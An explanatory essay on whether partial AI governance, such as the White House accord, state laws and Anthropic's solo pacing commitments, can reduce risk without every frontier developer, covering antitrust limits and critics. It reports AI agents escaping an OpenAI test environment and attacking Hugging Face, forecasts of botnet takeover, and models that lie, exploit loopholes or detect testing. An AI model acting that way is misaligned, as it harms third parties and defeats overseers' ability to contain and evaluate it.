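# Whether AI Governance Can Achieve Much Without Every Major Developer

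## What partial AI governance means and who can stay outside it

Partial AI governance consists of rules, agreements and company practices that hold some developers of advanced AI to a safety standard but not others. It includes promises that a few companies make together, laws that a single state or country passes, and precautions that a single company takes. No rule in force at the end of 2026 binds every company that builds the most capable models, so nearly all AI governance so far is partial.

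The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a recent example of partial governance. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page text at a lunch with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. It is a voluntary commitment to internal controls and outside audits, with no penalties or timeline. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed, as Stan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign*. Executives of the chipmaker AMD and the software firm Palantir also attended and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

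All six signatories are American, so the accord also leaves out every developer in China and Europe. How much would the six achieve by fully keeping their word when Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese companies can still train and release what they like?

### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Partial coordination is an agreement or shared practice that covers some frontier developers or states but not others, and those that take no part are outsiders. Who counts as an outsider depends on the agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists Microsoft and Amazon as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for exchanging safety information, but both are outsiders to the accord. xAI and Nvidia signed the accord but are not on that list.

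A unilateral measure is a safety step that one company or state takes without waiting for others. A common rule, by contrast, binds every frontier developer at once. Pacing means that a company deliberately develops AI capabilities more slowly than it could, and racing means that it develops them as fast as it can. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to pace itself, and much of the legal argument described below began with that essay.

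Many of the disputed measures are light-touch rules that require developers to disclose, test, report or submit to audits, without imposing licences, bans or limits on computing power. One example is New York's RAISE Act, which the legal scholar Salib (2025) defended in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*. Under the 2025 version he defended, a developer that spends at least $100 million on training must publish a safety protocol for its most powerful models. It must also adopt "appropriate" safeguards, which it chooses itself, against disasters that kill more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. If it does neither, the state's attorney general can sue for between $10 million and $30 million.

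### How many a measure covers and how hard it binds

Critics who call an AI agreement weak may mean that it leaves out important developers or that the developers it covers can ignore it. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other.

| | Aimed at some frontier developers | Aimed at all of them |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | The White House accord: six American companies | The Future of Life Institute's open letter of 2023, which asked every AI company to pause training for six months |
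| **Binding** | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026: large developers within the state's reach | No example yet; it would take a treaty, or matching laws in every country with a frontier developer |

The open letter came from an advocacy group concerned with existential risk and drew tens of thousands of signatures. No company paused, and Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was clearly because none could be confident that the others would follow. A measure can therefore be addressed to every developer without changing what any of them does. Conversely, if Congress made the accord law for its six signatories, it would still not apply to a developer in Hangzhou.

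Some rules are also more binding than others. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", which presumably means that a company will look bad if it breaks it. A contract is stronger because the other party can sue. A statute is stronger still, although a $30 million fine may seem a modest expense to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Four aims, and why coverage matters differently for each

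A safety measure may aim to slow AI development, make developers' practices safer, inform governments or reduce misuse. If many developers don't take part, the measure can do badly at one of these aims and quite well at another.

Slower development probably suffers most from gaps in coverage. In an essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation that a pause is meant to allow. Some of the restricted work may move to outsiders or grow among them, which is called leakage. Outsiders also benefit from any safety the pause provides without slowing their own work, which is called free riding. Anthropic has an interest in making its argument, because it excuses the company from pausing alone. That is a reason to check the argument against evidence of how rivals behave, but not to dismiss it.

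How much safer practice by only some developers can achieve depends a good deal on the kind of harm. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped a closed test environment at OpenAI. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Better containment at OpenAI would probably have prevented the attack, whatever its rivals were doing. This kind of risk is additive, meaning that each developer contributes to it separately, so an improvement by any one of them reduces the total risk.

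The least careful developer determines the size of a weakest-link risk. If a single badly controlled system could do irreparable damage to everyone, five careful companies cannot make up for a careless sixth. Their care still helps somewhat, because six careless companies would create six chances for disaster instead of one. How much partial measures can improve safety depends largely on whether the worst dangers are weakest-link risks.

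Governments can learn a lot from a few companies, since the leading ones usually encounter new capabilities first. California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois has added yearly independent audits from 2028, as Tam explains in *United States*. Each report is useful on its own, but where reporting is voluntary, the companies that report may be those with the least to hide. A government that hears only from them could think the industry is safer than it is.

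Protection against misuse depends on the weakest safeguard among the models capable of the task, because a person refused by one model can try another. A measure therefore has to cover only the developers whose models are that capable. If just two companies' models could help with a certain kind of cyberattack, covering those two would be enough until another developer caught up.

### The frontier developers at the end of 2026

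Any list of major developers depends on how one defines "major". In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, counted "at least five frontier AI labs", as Bloomberg Law reported in *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now also called SpaceXAI in the press) would make five. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia also train models, but their role as suppliers matters at least as much, since the others run on their chips and data centres.

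The main developers in China are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, ByteDance and Xiaomi. Mistral AI, in Paris, is the one European company regularly named as a frontier developer, and it qualifies only under a generous definition.

Some of these companies release open weights, which means that anyone can download the numerical parameters of a trained model and run it. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Mistral have released strong models this way, as Meta did in the United States with its Llama family. Google and OpenAI have published the weights of smaller models but kept their strongest ones closed. Anthropic offers its Claude models only as a service.

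People who run copies of open-weight models are outside an agreement among developers, even if every developer has signed it. A company that sells access to a model can refuse a request, watch for abuse and switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this for the copies that other people run, and those people can remove the safeguards with further training.

There are several ways to stay outside. Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign. A Chinese company that does no business in California has little to fear from the state's laws. A developer that trains its models for less than $100 million would have fallen below the threshold in the RAISE Act as Salib describes it, and someone who uses open weights doesn't have to be a developer.

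### What competition law lets rivals agree on

Companies that want to act together must reach agreements, and American antitrust law limits what competitors can agree to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They usually condemn a few kinds of agreement per se, including price fixing and restrictions on output, regardless of what the companies intended. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the law, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs can win three times their damages.

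Companies can share safety findings with fairly little legal risk under these rules. In 2014 the two federal agencies said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information carried little antitrust risk. Such exchanges cover technical matters such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* applies the same reasoning to exchanges about model vulnerabilities, incidents and malicious uses, but considers talks about release dates, training investment or the pace of innovation much closer to violating antitrust law.

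Companies have done some of this already. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, though only on models that were already public. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may have kept them from going further. That fear is hard to measure. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say off the record that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason for the lack of cooperation. But antitrust is also a convenient excuse for a company that would rather not share. By September 2026 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, was saying that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver to talk, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

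An agreed pause is a much harder case, because in form it is a promise among competitors to stop making their product. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out how one might run. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes after they have studied the danger and put safeguards in place. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each:

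- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. There is no agreement, so there is little risk.
- The companies sign a contract to pause. They have then agreed to curtail supply, and a court might well condemn that per se.
- Each company signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one company's model fails. This is easier to defend, but one firm's failed test still shuts down another firm's work.
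- A law requires the pause. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

The legal risk thus rises as the companies bind themselves more tightly, and disappears when the state imposes the restrictions. Felstead points out that notification, verification and penalties for cheating, which would make a pause hold, are also the evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

Precedent is discouraging for AI companies that might cite safety to defend an agreement to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from the dangers of price competition, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence outright. Some lawyers think AI companies could fare better. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's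 antitrust division, argues that agreements which prevent a catastrophe ultimately increase output, and that the law protects them as restraints ancillary to a legitimate purpose. It also reports that John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge believes the companies weakened their position by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on common safety protocols that delayed releases as a side effect.

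Courts may soon have to decide whether AI companies can legally agree to slow development. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four subscribers filed a proposed class action against the four companies on 18 September 2026. The subscribers allege a pact to slow development, formed largely on the day of Amodei's essay, when the heads of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. This looks like weak evidence of an agreement, since courts do not treat parallel behaviour alone as a conspiracy. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, only to companies agreeing to do so.

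Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption to permit a coordinated slowdown. More exact proposals already existed. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act shields joint research from per se condemnation and triple damages under antitrust law, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would amend it to cover restrictions that are demonstrably linked to reducing risk, limited in time and open to review. He also suggests copying the exemption Congress created in 2015 for sharing cyber-threat information.

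Even without legislation, the agencies could issue guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones on 23 February 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). In response, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) proposed safe harbours for collaborations with a combined market share of up to 20 per cent, or 25 per cent for research and development. A pact among the leading AI companies would almost certainly exceed both limits.

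Opposition to a full exemption is broad. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the two could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, made much the same complaint. Most of the antitrust experts who answered questions for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also rejected an exemption, though many would welcome guidance or a prompt official opinion on a specific plan.

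Guidance would only partly reassure the companies. They would know when the federal agencies would not take action, and a court might find the guidance persuasive, but a state attorney general or a group of subscribers could still sue. A statute that ordered developers to stop at defined danger thresholds would largely remove this legal risk for the companies it bound, but in June 2026 Felstead saw no sign that one was imminent.

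## The case that some developers acting can achieve much

A company can make its own models safer without an antitrust exemption. People who expect much from partial measures start with steps that one developer can take today, and argue that the effects spread to developers that never agreed to anything. They say voluntary action achieves a lot by itself and makes binding rules easier to get, but they don't claim that it is enough. Lawfare reports that Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI's risks call for a mix of voluntary action by companies and government action "that bind[s] everyone".

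Two of the view's main advocates, Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, work at Anthropic. Karnofsky earlier co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2022 a third advocate, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, made the case for slowing AI down. Amodei, however, thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, while Grace complained that people dismissed slowing down before thinking about it.

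### Cheap measures first

In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky describes three ways a frontier developer can reduce risk. It can develop cheap safety measures that other companies might adopt, and try out policies that regulators could later make compulsory. It can also collect data on what advanced AI can do, which is hard without access to the most capable models.

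Much of the argument depends on safeguards having a low "safety tax", the field's term for the speed or money that a developer gives up for safety. Karnofsky thinks that a company which chooses well can get very large benefits for "very small amounts" of this tax, as his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, quotes him. A low tax matters mainly because of its effect on rivals. A competitor can copy a safeguard that delays each release by three days and keep its place in the race, but probably only a law will make it adopt one that delays each release by six months. So a company may do more to get other developers to adopt a safeguard by lowering its tax than by accepting the full tax itself.

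The attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of what simple measures might look like. A commentator in Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), mostly sceptical of Amodei, suggested certified containment of test environments, agents with no more permissions than they need, fast incident reports and full civil liability for negligent releases. The commentator asked whether the world needs a global agreement on the pace of technology to keep an agent inside a badly configured test environment. The question was meant to criticise Amodei's larger plans, but it also supports the case for partial measures, because a developer can adopt nearly everything on that list, apart from the liability, without a rival's agreement.

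Governments may also be able to make AI meaningfully safer without significantly hindering innovation. The legal research institute LawAI argues that some policies would do this, and that governments should adopt them aggressively. It calls this strategy "radical optionality" because it aims to keep democratic governments able to make good decisions later.

Karnofsky also rejects the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer would like to slow down but none dares to go first. If he is right and some developers simply want to go fast, they will also resist a rule that applies to everyone, so agreeing on one may take a long time. This favors starting with measures that don't need their consent. Imitation is also likely to achieve less, because a developer that likes going fast will copy a safeguard only if doing so requires almost no sacrifice.

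### Each careful developer removes some of the risk

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is going on inside it, and whether the developer is willing to hold it back. He argues that, with several companies able to build powerful AI, each one's choices matter.

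How much some developers can reduce the total risk depends on how that risk is divided among them. Suppose, as a made-up example, that five developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one accident is just under 10 per cent. If two of them cut their own chance to half a per cent, the total falls to about 7 per cent, even though the other three change nothing. If instead one reckless developer has an 8 per cent chance and the other four have 0.4 per cent each, the total is again just under 10 per cent, but it would still be 8 per cent if the four careful developers eliminated their own risk entirely.

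Amodei has a partial answer to the second case. He expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A careful developer might reduce the danger from a reckless one as well as its own, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before the reckless company's agents exploit them. This seems plausible for cyberattacks. It probably requires the careful developers to have models at least as good as the reckless one's, which is one reason people who hold this view care so much about who is ahead.

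### The "race to the top"

Amodei calls his theory of how safety spreads between competitors the "race to the top". He means that a company can show that a responsible practice is possible and then let market pressure push other companies towards it. He says the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei describes several ways one company can influence the rest of the industry. It can publish a safety technique for others to use, or share a detailed analysis of risks that helps the public and officials oversee the whole industry better. His most concrete example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Almost without fail, he writes,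 those companies take much more interest in the practice once a few candidates have said this. He has sometimes seen customers and the press exert similar pressure.

This also takes away an excuse. A company that says a safeguard is impractical has a harder time once a successful competitor uses it.

The mechanism is believable, and AI companies do compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But the evidence is the recollection of the chief executive whose strategy it supports, and he doesn't say which practices spread or how completely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the hiring story but points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits. Recruits and journalists also respond to what they can see, such as a published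 policy or a refusal to sell something. A competitor that wants to win them back therefore has strong reason to match the visible practices, but less reason to match tedious work on, say, access permissions in its test environments.

Governments can also copy what some developers do. In an earlier interview transcribed by Podchaser, Karnofsky said that he was looking into safety standards under which AI companies would not build or deploy systems that posed too much risk. These standards would require tests for dangerous capabilities, and then rules that set the precautions for each test result. He thought that self-regulation or law could establish them. A company that has already run the tests and written the rules has done part of the legislature's work. Anthropic's position on legislation follows the same order. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei thinks legislation should start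 by requiring every frontier developer to engage in transparency practices.

However, a law based on developers' voluntary safety practices can require less than those practices do. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that it actually follows. If even a willing company does this, a law that requires similar documents may not get an unwilling company to adopt much of the practice behind them.

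### Spending a lead on safety

A leading company can spend some extra time on safety and stay ahead. If its nearest rival is four months behind, it can spend two months on testing without changing who leads. This partly answers Anthropic's objection that a solo pause would only change who leads the field.

Anthropic says that it has begun to do this. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a November 2026 post in which Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. (Alignment means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend.) He also writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Six weeks is a significant delay in a field that moves this fast, but Amodei's case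 for slowing down rests on what developers could do with "an extra year or two".

He applies the same reasoning to countries, writing that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible to get "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). But slowing down uses up a lead, and a company or country that wants to slow down a second time must first race to rebuild it.

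Grace's arguments are more fundamental, because she questions whether being first is worth so much. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) observed that one response to the fear of a world-conquering machine is to sooner build another that conquers the world without destroying it. She thought that trying to stop people from building such machines at all deserved at least some consideration. In notes on the essay, Matuschak takes her central point to be that the AI community had somehow come to think of slowing down as impossible or useless. The same people were wildly ambitious about technical work but gave up on slowing down almost at once.

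A few months later, Grace (2023) challenged the comparison with an arms race in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*. One side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case the developer that got there first loses along with everyone else. A developer that believes this has a selfish reason to be careful, whatever its rivals do or promise.

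The argument works only on developers that share the belief. Grace cites a survey in which nearly half of AI researchers saw a significant chance of extremely bad outcomes, up to human extinction. That suggests the belief is fairly common among researchers, but most of them don't decide when to train and release the next model.

### Amodei's plan, from solo steps to a treaty

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) turned these ideas into a plan in which each part needs more cooperation than the last. Amodei gave two reasons for publishing it in September 2026. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of systems would do. He worried that within six to twelve months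 a more capable group with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (Il Foglio, 2026) fairly objects that Amodei's essay does not explain how he arrived at this forecast.

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. He therefore wants developers to keep training, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up and for outsiders to confirm that it has.

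Each company hosts embedded evaluators, a team from an outside organisation such as the testing group METR. The team gets desks, badges, company laptops and most of the permissions of an internal risk team, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. It checks whether the company follows its stated practices, reports incidents, and helps assess both the training process and the finished model. Anthropic committed to this step alone.

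Amodei's frank reason for using evaluators is that, although Anthropic's own safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He claims that evaluators would make other promises checkable, including any later promise to slow down, but not that they would slow anything by themselves.

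The announcement is also a small test of the race to the top. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", though neither endorsed the full plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. A promise from the main competitor is roughly what the theory predicts. But Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators then got less access than the companies had promised.

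**Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Lawyers at Holland & Knight suggest one possible limit, under which a developer whose model can exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate must obtain specified alignment certifications before developing or deploying it further. Developers could also limit computing power, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI.

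Amodei claims that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. As quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he considers regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to coordinate, since it also covers those unwilling to take part. But laws take time, so he wants companies to set voluntary standards in parallel, and he expects this to work better if evaluators are already in place to check on every company.

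Amodei's proposal for coordination with authoritarian governments has four levels, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The lowest is a ban on AI help with biological weapons, the middle two are testing of powerful models before release and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and the highest is a full pause, which he considers unlikely because governments could hardly verify it. He does not ask anyone to go first in this part of his proposal, and he opposes a slowdown by American companies alone if Chinese companies stay free to advance. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, which he thinks would leave more room to negotiate.

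He models the speed limit on the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express' columnist replies that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. This is a serious problem for the speed limit but hardly affects the first step, because the evaluators would be inside the building.

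In November Amodei added five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, not just before releasing it, and the government could block training as well as sale. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei defends Anthropic's solo measures as first steps towards such a law.

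### What the view depends on

The value of these measures depends heavily on how likely disaster seems without them. Karnofsky thinks humanity is handling advanced AI about as badly as possible, but still puts the odds of a good outcome at roughly even if it stays reckless. He calls such an outcome "success without dignity". At even odds, reducing the risk by a few percentage points is well worth doing, and many easy measures together could reduce it by more. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain unless every developer stops will see little value in the same measures.

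The view also depends on careful development being enough to make AI safe. Amodei believes AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or of why he expects to notice if he is wrong. This seems to be the weakest part of Amodei's case. If the race to the top leads to a safety standard that is still far too low, matching the best company doesn't help much. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standard is "woefully inadequate".

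Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's example therefore has to improve its rivals' safety enough to outweigh the harm from speeding them up. He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, but nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic. He also says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind, which weakens the argument for leading.

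### Whether it is mostly for show

Many critics think companies like Anthropic adopt safety measures out of self-interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked for a slower one. His shorter companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Karpf also rejects Amodei's analogy between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because bank supervisors have government penalties behind them.

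Other critics suspect Anthropic of planning to burden its competitors. Il Foglio's commentator on the supposed cartel says Anthropic accepts a constraint and then asks the state to impose it on everybody else, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. The American Conservative adds that heavy rules would hurt new companies most, and questions how independent the evaluators are. Open Philanthropy, which has helped to fund METR, was co-founded by Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

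It is hard to believe both charges about the same measure, because an empty gesture would put no burden on a competitor that had to copy it. The reply to the first charge is that Anthropic gives up money, confidentiality and some of its managers' freedom by accepting the evaluators. Il Foglio's other commentator considers the commitment credible for this reason, and distinguishes it from the later steps of the plan, which are demands on competitors and governments. The six-week delay is a similar sacrifice. Amodei has also taken positions on legislation that a company seeking protection would probably avoid. He wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and he opposes any rule that would shield a company from liability because it had complied with an AI law.

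None of this proves good motives, but the case for partial action depends on them less than the critics suppose. If Anthropic contains its test agents properly because an escape would be embarrassing, the agents are still contained. Motive matters more for predicting when a company will stop taking precautions. A company that acts for its reputation will take them as long as the gains in goodwill, recruits and customers outweigh the drawbacks, and the hiring mechanism that Amodei describes depends on that calculation. The same calculation gives no reason to expect a company to accept a delay that would lose it the lead.

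## The case that only a rule for every developer will do

Many employees of frontier developers doubt that any company can slow down much on its own. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand of them published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that society may need to buy time, but that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow frontier development as a whole. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that they did not ask for a pause.

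Some company leaders supported the letter. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories were a small share of the workforce, and xAI was conspicuously missing. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* gives a first-day count of about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

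The signatories disagree about what should happen next. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), includes other signatories' comments. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic considers the risks too serious for voluntary commitments and wants binding oversight now. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing could do more harm than good, but would rather see a planned attempt than an improvised one. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic writes that "we can't do this unless everyone does". Alex Zhao of OpenAI thinks American companies could coordinate fairly easily and worries much more about an arms race with China.

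So a person can sign the statement without believing that partial measures achieve little. Amodei signed it and announced Anthropic's solo commitment about six weeks later.

### Why partial restraint might fail

The case for a common rule starts with what happens to a developer that slows down alone. If it uses a lead to work on safety, as Anthropic says it has begun to do, it can do so only until competitors catch up. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that this may not take long if everyone is racing to gain a lead. A developer that drops out of the race can still publish safety research, but the companies that stay in remain as dangerous as before.

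Carlsmith, like Karnofsky, doubts that the race is a true prisoner's dilemma, as Axios calls it, because a country may do better to hold back if its rival does. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if a country builds superintelligence first and 60 per cent if its rival does, so the country has good reason to race if its rival is racing. If neither races, the risk falls to 10 per cent. Racing while the rival holds back would therefore add 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and the country may well decide that the extra power is not worth it. Mutual racing and mutual restraint can both be stable, which makes the game more like what game theorists call a stag hunt.

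If Carlsmith is right, a common rule may not need harsh penalties, because it may be enough to verify to each side that the other is holding back. But he adds that a developer that doesn't believe in the danger may race regardless and refuse any common rule. Reassurance won't stop that developer, and its progress would put the others under pressure to race again.

Competition can also weaken the safety standards that companies set for themselves. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote in his comment on the statement that he had seen the pace of AI pressure developers to cut corners on safety. Jon Wolverton of Google had the impression that competition forces all developers to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Neither names a safeguard that a company dropped, and people who sign such a statement are probably more worried than their colleagues. Still, they have little to gain from describing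 their own industry this way.

Another reason for a common rule is that a disaster at one developer could harm everyone. In its *Summary* of a draft treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt, says catastrophe is the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" builds a superhuman AI with present methods. If so, loss of control would be a pure weakest-link risk.

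That conclusion depends on alignment being too hard for developers to solve in time. The full treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), does not fully defend this assumption, but it cites models that lie to users and exploit loopholes despite their developers' best efforts. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as believing that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

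However, Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive the other dangers they list, including AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their case for a worldwide halt therefore rests mainly on loss of control. Someone who worries more about ordinary cyberattacks than about loss of control has less reason to dismiss what a few careful developers can do.

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years, which is about as much as Amodei hopes to gain by slowing down. Both figures are rough guesses. Scher and colleagues consider a couple of years far too little because they think a halt may have to last for decades. So part of the disagreement over partial measures is about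 how long safety research will take.

### What weak rules can do

Much like MIRI, Michael Dickens (2026) wants a strong international ban on superintelligence until developers can prove it safe. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, he asks how much a weaker rule could reduce the risk of extinction in the meantime. He concludes that weaker rules can't do much about misalignment directly, but he supports them anyway.

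| Measure | How it could help | Dickens's reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Slow foreign developers and reduce the pressure to race | American companies mostly feel pressure from one another |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Show officials and the public what models can do, and supply triggers for stricter rules | Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, and finding a danger does not remove it |
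| Published safety frameworks | Let outsiders criticise a company's plans and press for better ones | Most frontier developers already publish them, and will drop them when they become inconvenient |
| Whistleblower protection | Bring dangerous conduct to light | The effect on extinction risk is probably small |
| Incident reports | Alert officials to frightening behaviour | There may be no incident, nobody may notice it, or it may come too late |
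| Advance notice of large training runs | Tell governments who is training what | Unclear what notice achieves without power to restrict the training |
| Security against model theft | Stop rivals from catching up by copying | Rules strict enough to work would no longer be weak |

He calls export controls the closest thing to a free win, since hardly any powerful group except the chipmakers dislikes them. He is too quick to dismiss the objection that controls encourage other countries to develop their own chip industries. A country that can't buy foreign chips has a stronger reason to make its own, even if that takes many years.

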